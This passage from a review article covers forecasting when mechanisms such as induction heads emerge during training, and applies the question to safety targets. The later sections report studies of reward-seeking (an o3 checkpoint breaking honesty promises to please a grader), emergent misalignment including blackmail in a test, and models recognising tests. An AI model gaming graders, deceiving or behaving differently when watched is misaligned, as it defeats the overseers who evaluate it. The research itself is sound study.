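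The researchers then retrained the models to check these estimates. The induction heads formed later when they ignored the most influential sequences (at most about 10% of the data in the period) and sooner when they repeated them. Doing the same with an equal number of random sequences had almost no effect. The model's ability to use context rose and fell with the strength of the heads, which supports Olsson and colleagues' view that the two are causally linked.

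Chen, Luo and Pan also used these interventions to test whether a particular batch of data sets off the sudden rise. The influential sequences were spread evenly over the period. In the 14-million-parameter model, the researchers replaced the influential sequences from updates 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from earlier or later in training, and these worked too. The head kept getting stronger even when they ignored a random 95% of the sequences in the window. They conclude that the mechanism builds up steadily and becomes visible after enough training.

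This agrees with solvable models of training such as Zucchet and colleagues', where no special batch of data triggers the rise. But the 95% result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the rise in this model runs from about update 1,200 to 2,000 and the intervention came after the head had started to form. The result shows that a head can keep forming on little data once it has started, but it doesn't show whether a head would start forming on so little.

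The fitted law also makes the result less surprising. Ignoring 95% of the sequences amounts to cutting the batch size by a factor of 20. Under the law, this should make the full wait only about three times as long in updates.

A developer could use these findings to change when a mechanism appears. Chen, Luo and Pan had a language model describe the patterns in the most influential sequences and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this text raised the induction score at the end of the period by 10% to 16% in all four models, although the patterns came only from the smallest one. Aoyama and colleagues' law would not predict such a shift, because it does not depend on what the text contains.

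The smallest Pythia model also gives reason to doubt that the law can leave out model size. All Pythia models use batches of 1,024 sequences and contexts of 2,048 tokens, so the law predicts the same emergence time for each, about 390 updates. In the 14-million-parameter model, which was not part of the fit, emergence started after about three times as many updates. The periods that Chen, Luo and Pan chose for analysis also end earlier in larger models, at 2,000 updates for this one, 1,200 for the next, then 1,000, and 800 for the largest. Emergence time may therefore be independent of model size only above some minimum size. The 14-million-parameter model represents each token with 128 numbers, compared with 768 in the smallest model that Aoyama and colleagues trained.

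### Syntactic heads and the size of the dataset

Induction heads are a test of theories about training time. The closest comparison for theories about the amount of data comes from BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* that BERT acquires syntactic heads abruptly. These heads attend from a word to a grammatically related one, such as from an adjective to its noun. In three runs with different seeds, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 updates. The syntactic heads appeared at the start of this drop, and scores on a grammar test rose soon afterwards.

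To test whether the model needs these heads, Chen and colleagues added a penalty on attention between grammatically related words. The heads did not form, and the model never acquired the more complex grammatical abilities. But applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 updates made the model better for a while. The researchers infer that the syntactic heads compete with another useful strategy, which the model learns sooner if the penalty suppresses the heads.

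In these experiments, training time and the amount of data grew together. Catteau and colleagues separated the two by training a smaller BERT, with four layers of eight heads, on fixed datasets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences of 128 tokens each. The same words stayed hidden throughout training. They trained five networks on each dataset and evaluated each network at the point where its loss on new text was lowest. In 1,000 sentences from the Wall Street Journal, they measured the share of words whose grammatical parent received the most attention from the best single head.

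This share rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes, and the loss on new text changed abruptly in the same range. Networks trained on small datasets began to overfit early and never showed the sudden drop in loss. More training therefore did not make up for the missing data, which is consistent with the amount of data having its own threshold.

The five runs also differed most from each other near the rise, but this spread alone cannot distinguish a second-order transition from a first-order transition or a steep crossover. Large fluctuations are typical of a second-order transition, the kind that occurs in Catteau and colleagues' solvable model. In a first-order transition, some runs could get stuck in the old solution while others escape. A steep crossover would also make runs differ, because small differences between networks matter most where the curve is steepest. The runs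 shared the same training sequences, so the spread does not include the effect of drawing a different dataset.

Several other features of the experiment limit what it can establish:

- The networks all had the same size, so the experiment cannot distinguish a true transition from a crossover.
- The comparison with the theory is qualitative. The solvable model did not predict the number of sequences at which the heads would appear.
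- The theory describes the best solution for a regularised loss, while the experiment stopped training early. The threshold then depends on the learning rate, as Catteau and colleagues acknowledge.

Their theory also predicts that features emerge in a cascade, strongest first. In BERT, heads for the four most common grammatical relations emerged at about the same dataset size. The four relations may be about equally strong, since equally strong features share a threshold in the solvable model, or BERT may learn them as a group, which the solvable model does not describe. Nobody can yet measure the strength of a grammatical relation independently, so for now either a cascade or a single threshold would fit the theory.

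A more demanding test would vary the network's width. In the solvable model, the threshold number of sequences is proportional to the number of entries in each token's code. Catteau and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment across model sizes to find out what in BERT corresponds to that number of entries.

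## How much warning does training give before a mechanism forms?

Catteau and colleagues' BERT runs differed most from one another near the dataset size at which syntactic heads appeared. Growing variation like this is one warning sign physicists look for before a transition. How much warning there is depends on the type of transition and on how training gets from the old solution to the new one.

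### Softening before a transition

In the quadratic-plus-quartic example, suppose a network sits at m = 0 while r slowly falls towards zero. The effective loss has curvature r at that point, so gradient descent undoes a small disturbance in about 1/r units of time. As r falls from 1 to 0.1, recovery takes ten times as long and random fluctuations become about three times as wide. Researchers call this critical slowing down. *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) explains that, in a series of measurements, the variance rises and each measurement becomes more similar to the one before it. Researchers have looked for these signs before ecosystem shifts and epileptic seizures.

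The warning signs can also be absent or misleading. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019) describes systems whose valley narrows before the change, so variance and correlation fall instead of rising. *Network resilience* (2020) adds that slowing down in noisy biological systems doesn't always mean a transition is coming.

A first-order transition gives less warning. In the example with a sixth-order term, the curvature at m = 0 is again r. The new solution becomes the better one at r = 1, where a disturbance at m = 0 still dies away in 1 unit of time, compared with 0.8 at r = 1.2. Nothing near m = 0 signals the change, because it depends on the depth of a distant minimum. If the network stays at m = 0 as r falls further, recovery keeps slowing and takes 10 units by r = 0.1.

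Noise can shorten this warning by carrying the network over the barrier early. At r = 0.5, recovery takes only 2 units, and the factor that governs a jump, e^(−Λ × barrier), is about 0.2 for Λ = 100. For Λ = 10,000 the factor is below 10⁻⁷⁰, so a large system would stay at the old solution until that solution was nearly unstable.

Lavie and colleagues conclude that the start of copying in softmax attention is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities", whereas growing fluctuations would give warning of the first transition in linear attention. They mean that measurements on the network give no warning of the softmax jump, since their own theory does predict it from the training settings. They compare networks trained on different amounts of data, so their results don't show how much warning there is within a single run.

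### Warning within a single run

Gradient descent responds to the slope at its current position, so the change depends on when the old solution loses stability, not on when the new one becomes better. In many solvable models of training, including Saxe and colleagues' linear network and the attention heads of Sagitova and colleagues, the early state is already unstable. With fixed data and settings, r doesn't drift towards zero during the run, so there is no critical slowing down to detect. The warning is instead the growth of a small deviation throughout the plateau.

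In the linear network, two early measurements can predict when the network will learn a feature. For a feature of strength 1 and a starting value of 0.0001, the network has learned 0.07% of the feature at time 1 and 0.54% at time 2. The ratio of these values gives the growth rate, and the formula for the learning curve then predicts that the network will pass the halfway point at time 4.6. The error has hardly changed by the second measurement. But the forecaster has to know which feature to measure, and the noise has to be well below half a percent.

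If a barrier surrounds the old solution, such growth may not occur. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, trained small transformers on tasks that required combining several earlier tokens, where finding only some of them gave little or no benefit. With few tokens to combine, all runs took about the same time to succeed. With more tokens, the waiting times became almost memoryless: a run that had already waited a long time was hardly any closer to success than one that had just started. Elapsed training time therefore can't forecast such an event, although a part of the mechanism that has already formed might still help.

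Dong also tested whether the noise in ordinary training behaves like thermal noise, as equilibrium theory assumes. Thermal noise is equally strong everywhere and in all directions, but the noise from small batches shrinks where the gradients shrink and is much stronger in some directions than others. Dong tested six training settings, including learning rate, batch size and dropout (randomly switching off units), and none passed. The formulas for fluctuations near a transition therefore need to be checked before they are applied to normal training.

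### Are sudden abilities an artefact of scoring?

A test score may rise suddenly without any sudden change in the network. In 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability of language models emergent if smaller models performed at chance and larger ones well above it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that the jumps might be a "mirage" created by all-or-nothing scoring. As with the long chains of steps in Forner and colleagues' task, an answer of many tokens counts only if every token is right, so the score can rise sharply while the probability of getting each token right rises smoothly.

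Later work found that the choice of score explains only some cases of emergence, so forecasting requires more than a better score. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) rescored two sets of exam questions with continuous measures, such as the probability that the model gives to the correct choice. Performance still began to improve only once the pre-training loss had fallen below a certain value. They therefore propose defining emergence by loss instead of model size.

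Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, question how the sceptics counted emergent abilities. A task qualified only if the difference between the best and worst scores was at least 100 times the median difference between successive models. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% for four models of increasing size give a ratio of 8.5, so the task would not have counted despite the leap from 20% to 90%. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that sharp changes also occur in continuous measures and in networks' internal representations. They consider it an open question which changes in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism.

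### Seeds that split into two groups

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a third explanation for sudden jumps in ability. They trained transformers with 200 random seeds per model size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, some runs could add the longer numbers and the rest mostly could not. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained only one model per size would probably have seen a sudden jump.

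The two groups remained when the researchers scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, so all-or-nothing scoring was not the cause. They found a similar split in the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer, then trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, with 80 seeds per mixture. With 5% questions, almost every run scored near zero because it didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, the runs split into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored around or above chance. The runs formed only one group when compared by ordinary training loss, so monitoring that loss would not have revealed the split.

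A split between seeds can be a warning because some runs succeed before most do. In the addition task, the runs split into two groups as soon as the models had three layers or two heads per layer, well before most runs could do the longer sums. But detecting a split can take many runs. If 5% of runs succeed, even 20 runs have only a 64% chance of including a success. Zhao and colleagues worked with small or partly reset models because training many large ones takes too much compute.

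Runs should fall into two groups if training can settle in either of two valleys. Two groups can also appear when every run is heading for the same solution but gets there at a different time. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports such differences in timing in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds per size. The models had to continue a repeated string of numbers. Every model with at least 160 million parameters learned to do this, though at different times, and some smaller ones never did.

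In one 410-million-parameter model, the probability of the right answer stayed near zero for most of training and then rose to about 0.6 between two checkpoints. Copying attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the improvement. But the checkpoints were 1,000 updates apart, so the rise could have taken several hundred updates and still looked this abrupt.

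When a mechanism's emergence time depends on the seed, that time is random only before training starts. The law that Aoyama and colleagues fitted gives one emergence time for each batch size and context length, so it predicts the same time for every seed. A measurement taken during the run might predict how the time differs between seeds.

### Forecasting induction heads run by run

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested this on induction heads and scored its forecasts the way a weather service scores its own. The paper is dated July 2026 and appeared online in September. Its only author, Gunner Levi Howe, names no institution and ran the experiments on one consumer graphics card. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication.

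The main experiment trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language, representing each token with 256 numbers. Thirty of them had two layers, were trained on text with repeated passages, and differed only in their random seed. The other 15 were controls that could not form induction heads. Ten of these had no repetition in their training data, and five had only one layer.

The warning signal is the formation of the copy head, detected when a first-layer head's score for attending to the previous token reaches 0.10. The signal is used to forecast when the network's loss on repeated text will be at least 2 lower than on new text, meaning the network gives the right token about seven times the probability it does on new text.

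Events occurred after 5,650 to 7,400 updates, and the alarm came a median of 975 updates earlier, or about 15% of the time to the event. Runs with earlier alarms had earlier events, with a rank correlation of 0.977. Howe used half of the 30 runs to set an interval from 825 to 1,125 updates after the alarm, and it contained the event in all 15 of the others. Guessing the midpoint of this interval would have been off by at most 150 updates in those 15 runs, compared with up to 875 for the best single guess for all runs without the alarm.

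A threshold on the training loss, which Howe chose with hindsight, ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 updates. By then the drop had practically begun. Small early gains on repeated text did not predict the timing at all.

Howe then fixed the rule and applied it to new runs.

| Test | What changed | Events inside the interval | False alarms in controls |
|---|---|---|---|
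| Remaining seeds | nothing | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| First blind test | wider model (320), less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Second blind test | different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Third blind test, revised rule | different learning rate | 5 of 5 | none |

The revision was necessary because halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between alarm and event. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the time to the event, so Howe replaced the fixed gap with a ratio that places the event at about 1.19 times the alarm time. The interval in the third test ran from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time, or between updates 5,550 and 6,800 for an alarm at update 5,000. This interval is four times as wide as the original one, so the five successes are less impressive than they look.

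Howe also built a language to make the rule fail, in which knowing the previous token helps to predict the next one even without repetition. Copy heads formed in all ten controls, so the rule gave a false alarm in every one. Requiring an early gain on repeated text at the same time as the copy head removed all ten false alarms. This stricter rule gave a median warning of 1,900 updates in the ten networks that formed induction heads.

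With the right choice of signal for each language, none of the study's 33 controls caused a false alarm, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9% at 95% confidence. Howe registered the predictions in advance in a personal public repository rather than with a third party. All the blind tests concern one mechanism in two-layer networks trained on artificial languages.

Evidence from public models supports this order of events. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports that the strongest previous-token score in two Pythia models rose from 0.37 at update 512 to 0.95 at update 1,000, and that induction followed in the same period. Howe found that the copy head formed before the induction ability in two generations of OLMo, a separate family of language models. In the second generation, the copy head was present at 1 billion tokens, and the induction ability had appeared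 by the next checkpoint, at 21 billion. Checkpoints this far apart can confirm the order but not the ratio.

Dong, who also has no institutional affiliation, provides the closest thing to an independent check. In five Pythia models, induction heads passed a score of 0.5 at 1.24 times the point in training where the copy head did. Dong then used that fixed ratio to predict the timing in six other Pythia models, with a median error of 5%. All Pythia models share one batch size and context length and form induction heads at about the same time, which made the prediction easier. The two studies use different thresholds, so the closeness of their ratios, 1.19 and 1.24, is partly luck.

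These forecasts are compatible with Lavie and colleagues' claim that softmax attention gives no warning, although Dong presents them as a counterexample. That claim is about the formation of the copy head. Dong's and Howe's forecasts use the copy head to predict the second half of the mechanism, which doesn't help to predict the copy head itself.

### Progress measures and the local learning coefficient

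A progress measure tracks a mechanism's formation inside the network, before the mechanism changes the network's behaviour. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues developed such measures for networks that learn to add numbers modulo a prime. They found that a trained network does the sum using trigonometric identities, then measured how much of this circuit was present at earlier checkpoints. The circuit grew steadily while accuracy on new examples stayed low. Progress measures are the closest practical counterpart to an order parameter, but researchers can develop them only after understanding the mechanism in a trained network.

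The local learning coefficient can be defined without knowing the mechanism. It measures how quickly the region of low-loss weights around a solution shrinks as the allowed loss decreases. For a single weight w with loss w², the weights with loss below ε form an interval whose length is proportional to ε^(1/2), so the coefficient is 1/2. For w⁴, the loss is flatter around its minimum and the coefficient is 1/4. In the quadratic-plus-quartic example, the coefficient at m = 0 is 1/2 while r is positive and 1/4 exactly at the threshold, so it is related to the softening that precedes a second-order transition.

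Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient throughout the training of transformers on two kinds of task. Its changes coincided with stages in the networks' structure and behaviour. But the researchers matched the two only after training, and Barez and colleagues report that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition. They make the same criticism of nearly all evidence that internal changes give early warning.

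In one set of Howe's grokking experiments, a measure computed from the network's internal activity, without labels, seemed to give 34,200 updates of warning. It failed when Howe fixed the prediction in advance and tested it on new runs. It gave false alarms in networks that never generalised, and it had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training procedure. The overall size of the weights predicted grokking well under normal training, but its median warning fell to zero when Howe held that size fixed during training.

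### A signal from a bifurcation

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, derives a warning signal that needs neither labels nor a known circuit. The method attaches a probe to the network's internal representations and lets it describe them as K clusters of equal width. The probe does not affect the network's training. If β is one divided by the squared width of a cluster, and v is the largest variance of the representations in any direction, then all the clusters coincide until β exceeds

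β_c = 1/v

Beyond this point, the single merged cluster becomes unstable and the clusters separate. If v = 4, for example, they separate once β passes 0.25. The warning signal is β/β_c, the ratio of β to its critical value. The calculation has the same form as the one for the quadratic-plus-quartic transition.

In a grokking experiment, the ratio had passed its threshold by update 100, about 8,400 updates before test accuracy moved. In an image model whose representations were gradually collapsing, the ratio responded eight epochs (passes through the data) before the usual measure did. Both lead times come from one seed per condition, and Yang reports no false-alarm rate.

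The long lead in grokking is also less useful than it appears. The old state becomes unstable at the threshold, but the wait after that depends on weight decay, the penalty on large weights. Yang finds that halving weight decay makes the wait about 2.3 times as long, and none of three runs without weight decay generalised. An alarm at update 100 is therefore little help in predicting whether the model will generalise after a thousand updates, after a hundred thousand, or not at all.

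### Which signals came from theory

| Signal | Where it came from | Evidence on timing |
|---|---|---|
| Slower recovery, wider fluctuations | solvable models with a second-order transition | no measured lead time for attention heads |
| Ratio β/β_c | exact calculation for the probe, not the network | one seed per condition |
| Local learning coefficient | general theory of loss landscapes | matched to events afterwards |
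| Progress measures | taking apart finished networks | matched to events afterwards |
| Copy-head score | observation of the circuit; ratio fitted to runs | three blind tests |

The signal with the best record on timing did not come from a solvable model, and the existing equations would have given no reason to choose it. In Muşat and colleagues' equations for a complete induction head, the copy strength is the last of the three to grow. With 100 pairs in the prompt, attention to the previous token reaches 10% only after about 99% of the wait, leaving a warning of about 1% of the wait. In Howe's networks, the warning was about 16%. Their data and architecture differ from those in the equations, so the comparison isn't a direct test, but it means that theory does not yet account for the length of the warning. Howe hypothesizes that competition between things the network could learn next may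 set the ratio.

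## Could this theory forecast a safety-relevant capability?

Howe's forecasts relied on a circuit that researchers had already analyzed in detail, in networks similar to those used to set the rule. A developer worried about cheating or deception usually doesn't have an analyzed circuit for that behavior, or similar networks from which to set a rule.

### What a forecast needs

A forecast has five requirements. Induction heads are the best case so far, and they don't fully meet all of them.

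1. A mechanism named in advance. Induction heads qualify today because researchers had already found them in trained transformers. No theory predicted them beforehand.
2. An order parameter that researchers can measure. The prefix-matching score is easy to compute at any checkpoint.
3. A control parameter that a developer can read off a real training run. Developers choose the batch size and context length themselves. Repetition in the text also matters, but averages over a corpus describe it poorly.
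4. A calibrated constant, which turns a scaling law into a date. Aoyama and colleagues' constant works fairly well for models like those they fitted, but its dates were several times too early for Olsson and colleagues' small models.
5. A known link from the mechanism to behaviour. Chen, Luo and Pan's retraining experiments support such a link for induction heads, though it is looser for in-context learning as a whole.

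Solvable models have helped to explain why the heads form suddenly and which settings might matter. They did not supply the constant.

### Reward-seeking

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The grader is often an automatic procedure, such as a set of tests for code. Developers want a model that does what they and its users intend, but training could instead produce a reward-seeking model, which does whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two models behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

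Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, get around this by changing what the model believes about its grader. They train two copies of the model on synthetic documents such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a compact way of building lists in code and users prefer explicit loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. If R is the share of programs written in the compact style, the order parameter is

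gap = log-odds of R when the grader prefers that style − log-odds of R when users prefer it

A positive gap means that the model favors what the grader rewards over what users want. The documents have to make these conflict, because a helpful model might otherwise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

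They then tested checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during the run, while comparisons that left out the grader changed little. The largest reported change was on a task where the model could finish its work by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken if the grader rewards completion | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
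|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

This is a workable order parameter, but measuring it takes a lot of compute, since each measurement requires training two copies on about 20 million tokens each. It rises over the run, but the results don't establish a threshold, so it isn't clear that the rise is a phase transition.

The control parameter is harder to identify. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points, so the amount of reinforcement learning can't be the only thing that matters. The effect may also not carry over to other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, in which the effect did not appear. One null result from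 a course project doesn't overturn the o3 findings, but it means nobody can assume that a constant from o3 applies to other models.

It is also uncertain which motivation to forecast. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that training could favour equally, and that it is far from certain any of them will arise. A forecaster who measured only beliefs about the grader could miss the other motivations.

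### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. For example, the fine-tuned model said that AI should rule over humans.

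Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced a stronger version of the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and 99% were coherent. The effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and also when the researchers froze the original weights and trained only a rank-1 adapter, which adds a single direction to the network's internal activity. This direction rotated within a short window of training, and the researchers linked the rotation to a sharp change in behaviour.

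*Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (Arnold and Lörch, 2025) defines order parameters in plain English, such as how aligned or how wordy an answer is, and uses a language model to score them at each checkpoint. It then calculates how much of the total change in the trained model's answers each order parameter captures. The behaviour changed after the size of the gradient peaked, so the peak might serve as a warning. Someone would still have to set an alarm rule in advance and test it on new runs, as Howe did for copy heads.

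Of the three safety targets considered here, emergent misalignment comes closest to the solvable models. It has a measurable order parameter, a sharp change during training and, in the rank-1 case, a single direction to track. But a sharp change in one run can be a crossover rather than a true phase transition, and existing theories of attention do not explain why training on insecure code should affect answers about politics.

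The control parameter is again the weak point. In one of Betley and colleagues' controls, the user asked for the same insecure code for a security class, and the misalignment did not appear. A forecast based on the number of flawed programs would therefore be wrong. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found a similar problem in a version of Google's Gemini trained on answers written by a teacher model. The trained model sometimes got the date wrong, and in a contrived test it sometimes resorted to blackmail. Having a different teacher answer certain small sets of prompts removed both behaviours, but deleting those prompts did not. The researchers still don't know which features of the data pass such behaviours on.

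### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Researchers can look for this awareness in what a model writes or in its internal activity, and the results can differ. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. Suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, which is evidence of a causal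 link. A model could use much the same information to recognise a grader in training and a safety test, though the two kinds of awareness are not quite the same.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) provides some evidence on how this ability depends on model size. Chaudhary and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The classifiers were better at separating tests from real use in larger models, with performance rising roughly as a power law in model size. These results measure whether the information is present in a model, but the safety risk depends on whether the model acts on it.

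Test awareness also makes the other two targets harder to measure. If a model recognises a question about misalignment as a test, the share of bad answers understates the problem. Partly for this reason, Højmark and colleagues instil beliefs through training instead of stating them in the prompt. They found that models sometimes treated a grader's stated preference as a trap and chose the opposite.

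| Requirement | Reward-seeking | Emergent misalignment | Awareness of being tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism named in advance | behaviour named, circuit unknown | one direction in small adapters | internal signal, circuit unknown |
| Order parameter | gap between two trained copies | share of misaligned answers | classifier score |
| Control parameter | amount and variety of reinforcement learning, with no agreed measure of variety | fine-tuning time; no scale for the kind of data | model size; role of training data unclear |
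| Calibrated constant | none | none | fitted for some open models |
| Link to behaviour | measured directly | measured directly | shown by intervention in one model |

### Equations for reinforcement learning

The solvable models in earlier sections mostly learn from correct answers, whereas reward-seeking arises from training on scores. *RL Perceptron*, by Patel, Lee and colleagues, derives exact equations for a single unit that learns from rewards in high dimensions, and finds that rare rewards delay learning. But the unit has no way to represent its grader, so the model can't describe reward-seeking.

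Another approach ignores the weights and treats training as selection among behaviours. It borrows an equation that George Price published in 1970 for evolutionary biology. Let p be the share of attempts that show some trait, and let an update multiply the probability of each attempt by a weight that depends on its reward. Then

change in p = covariance(weight, trait) / average weight

Suppose a model reasons about the grader in 10% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the others succeed 50% of the time. If the update gives successes a weight of 2 and failures a weight of 1, the average weights are 1.6 and 1.5, and the share of attempts that reason about the grader rises from 10% to 10.6%. If the success rates stayed the same, that share would reach 74% after 50 updates.

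A trait can spread in this way even if the grader doesn't score it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small table of possible actions, where the reward depends only on each action's quality. The trait spreads in runs where it is more common among the better actions and declines in runs where it is more common among the worse ones. The equation reproduces the trait's path.

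The equation has two limitations for forecasting. The covariance changes as the model learns, so one measurement during training isn't enough to predict the later path. The covariance is also zero if no attempt shows the trait, so the equation can describe how a behaviour spreads but not how it first appears, which is often what a safety forecaster most wants to know.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that aims to measure how much each training pressure contributes to the change in a trait. It also predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. The team tested the framework on several training pipelines and models. Such tests can show that it measures the contributions correctly, but forecasting a trait also requires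 knowing how the pressures will change later in the run.

A toy model in an earlier post, *Physics of RL*, makes the reasoning behind this prediction explicit. In each environment,

expected reward = z·x + (1 − z)·y

where z is the probability that the model reasons about reward, x is its success rate when it does, and y is its success rate when it relies on habits specific to that environment. At the start, z is tiny and x is larger than y. Training increases z because reward-seeking works better, but it also improves the local habits, which shrinks the advantage x − y. If the habits catch up soon enough, reward-seeking never takes over.

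Variety changes the outcome if reasoning about reward transfers between environments and local habits don't. A simplified calculation shows how. With N environments and full transfer, ordinary gradient ascent makes z grow at a rate of about N(x − y)z² while z is small. Starting from z₀, this gives

z(t) = 1/(1/z₀ − N·G(t))

where G is the advantage x − y added up over training so far. The formula has the same shape as the one for Ren and colleagues' features, so z stays low for a long time and then rises suddenly. If the local habits catch up by the time G reaches 10, reward-seeking takes over only when N is larger than about 1/(10z₀).

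| Initial probability of reward-seeking | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 100 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 |

This is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The simulations in *Physics of RL* also produced a nearly straight boundary, including when the environments differed from one another. If the run is long enough for z to take off, dividing a fixed amount of training among more environments has a similar effect, because each local habit then improves more slowly.

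The exponent depends on the training algorithm. Under an update that reweights whole attempts, as in the example with weights of 1 and 2, z grows at a rate proportional to z instead of z². The number of environments needed then grows only with the logarithm of 1/z₀, so it would double between the first and last rows of the table instead of rising a hundredfold. Two-layer networks showed the same sensitivity to the algorithm.

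The post warns against taking the details of its model too seriously. The model sorts every attempt into one of two types, and assumes that transfer between environments adds up linearly and that better habits don't help the reward-seeking strategy. A reader raises a more basic objection in a comment, that arithmetic also generalises across environments. Varied training should favour any broadly useful skill, so the model must be supported by evidence that reward-seeking has an advantage over harmless general reasoning.

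A fitted threshold can fail outside the range of settings used to fit it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can discover something new, using models of up to 85 million parameters trained in an artificial world. Below a threshold, training only sharpened the model's existing tendencies. Above it, the model discovered a rarely used action and applied it across different rules. A single formula fitted to thirteen training recipes predicted the result of a left-out recipe if its settings lay between those of the others. It failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes, the cases where a developer would want a forecast.

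*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape (2026)* predicts the order of events but not their timing. It extends the theory behind the local learning coefficient to reinforcement learning, and concludes that training should move from simple policies that do badly to complex ones that do well. An agent in a small grid world made this move in steps, and the coefficient rose each time performance improved. If reward-seeking requires a more complex policy than local habits do, the theory would suggest that reward-seeking emerges later, but nobody can yet say how complex either policy is in a language model.

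### Forecasts without a solvable model

Developers already forecast some capabilities by extrapolation. For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. This works when smaller models already solve some of the problems, but if they all score at chance, there is no trend to extrapolate.

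In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on a task makes the jump from chance performance occur in smaller models, and that more fine-tuning data moves the jump to even smaller ones. They fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data, fitted a curve to where the jump occurred, and extended the curve to estimate where it would occur without fine-tuning. On four standard benchmarks, including school mathematics and general knowledge, this method could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would perform above chance.

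This method meets the five requirements differently. It requires a named task and a test score, and takes its constant from the smaller models, but researchers can use it without knowing the mechanism. That is a considerable advantage for a dangerous skill such as finding flaws in software. However, the method can forecast only a short way ahead, and fine-tuning shows what a model can learn to do. Fine-tuning a small model to seek reward would show that it can learn to do so, but would give little evidence about whether a larger model will start seeking reward without being taught.

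*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that one direction in the change to each weight matrix accounts for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning from reinforcement learning. This direction changes almost linearly during training, so the researchers could extrapolate later weights from early checkpoints. A developer could test the extrapolated model for reward-seeking before continuing the run. But the 99% refers to performance on reasoning tasks, and a rare unwanted behaviour could depend on the rest of the weight change. A linear forecast would also fail at a real phase transition, where the direction of change shifts.

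### The dispute over its value for safety

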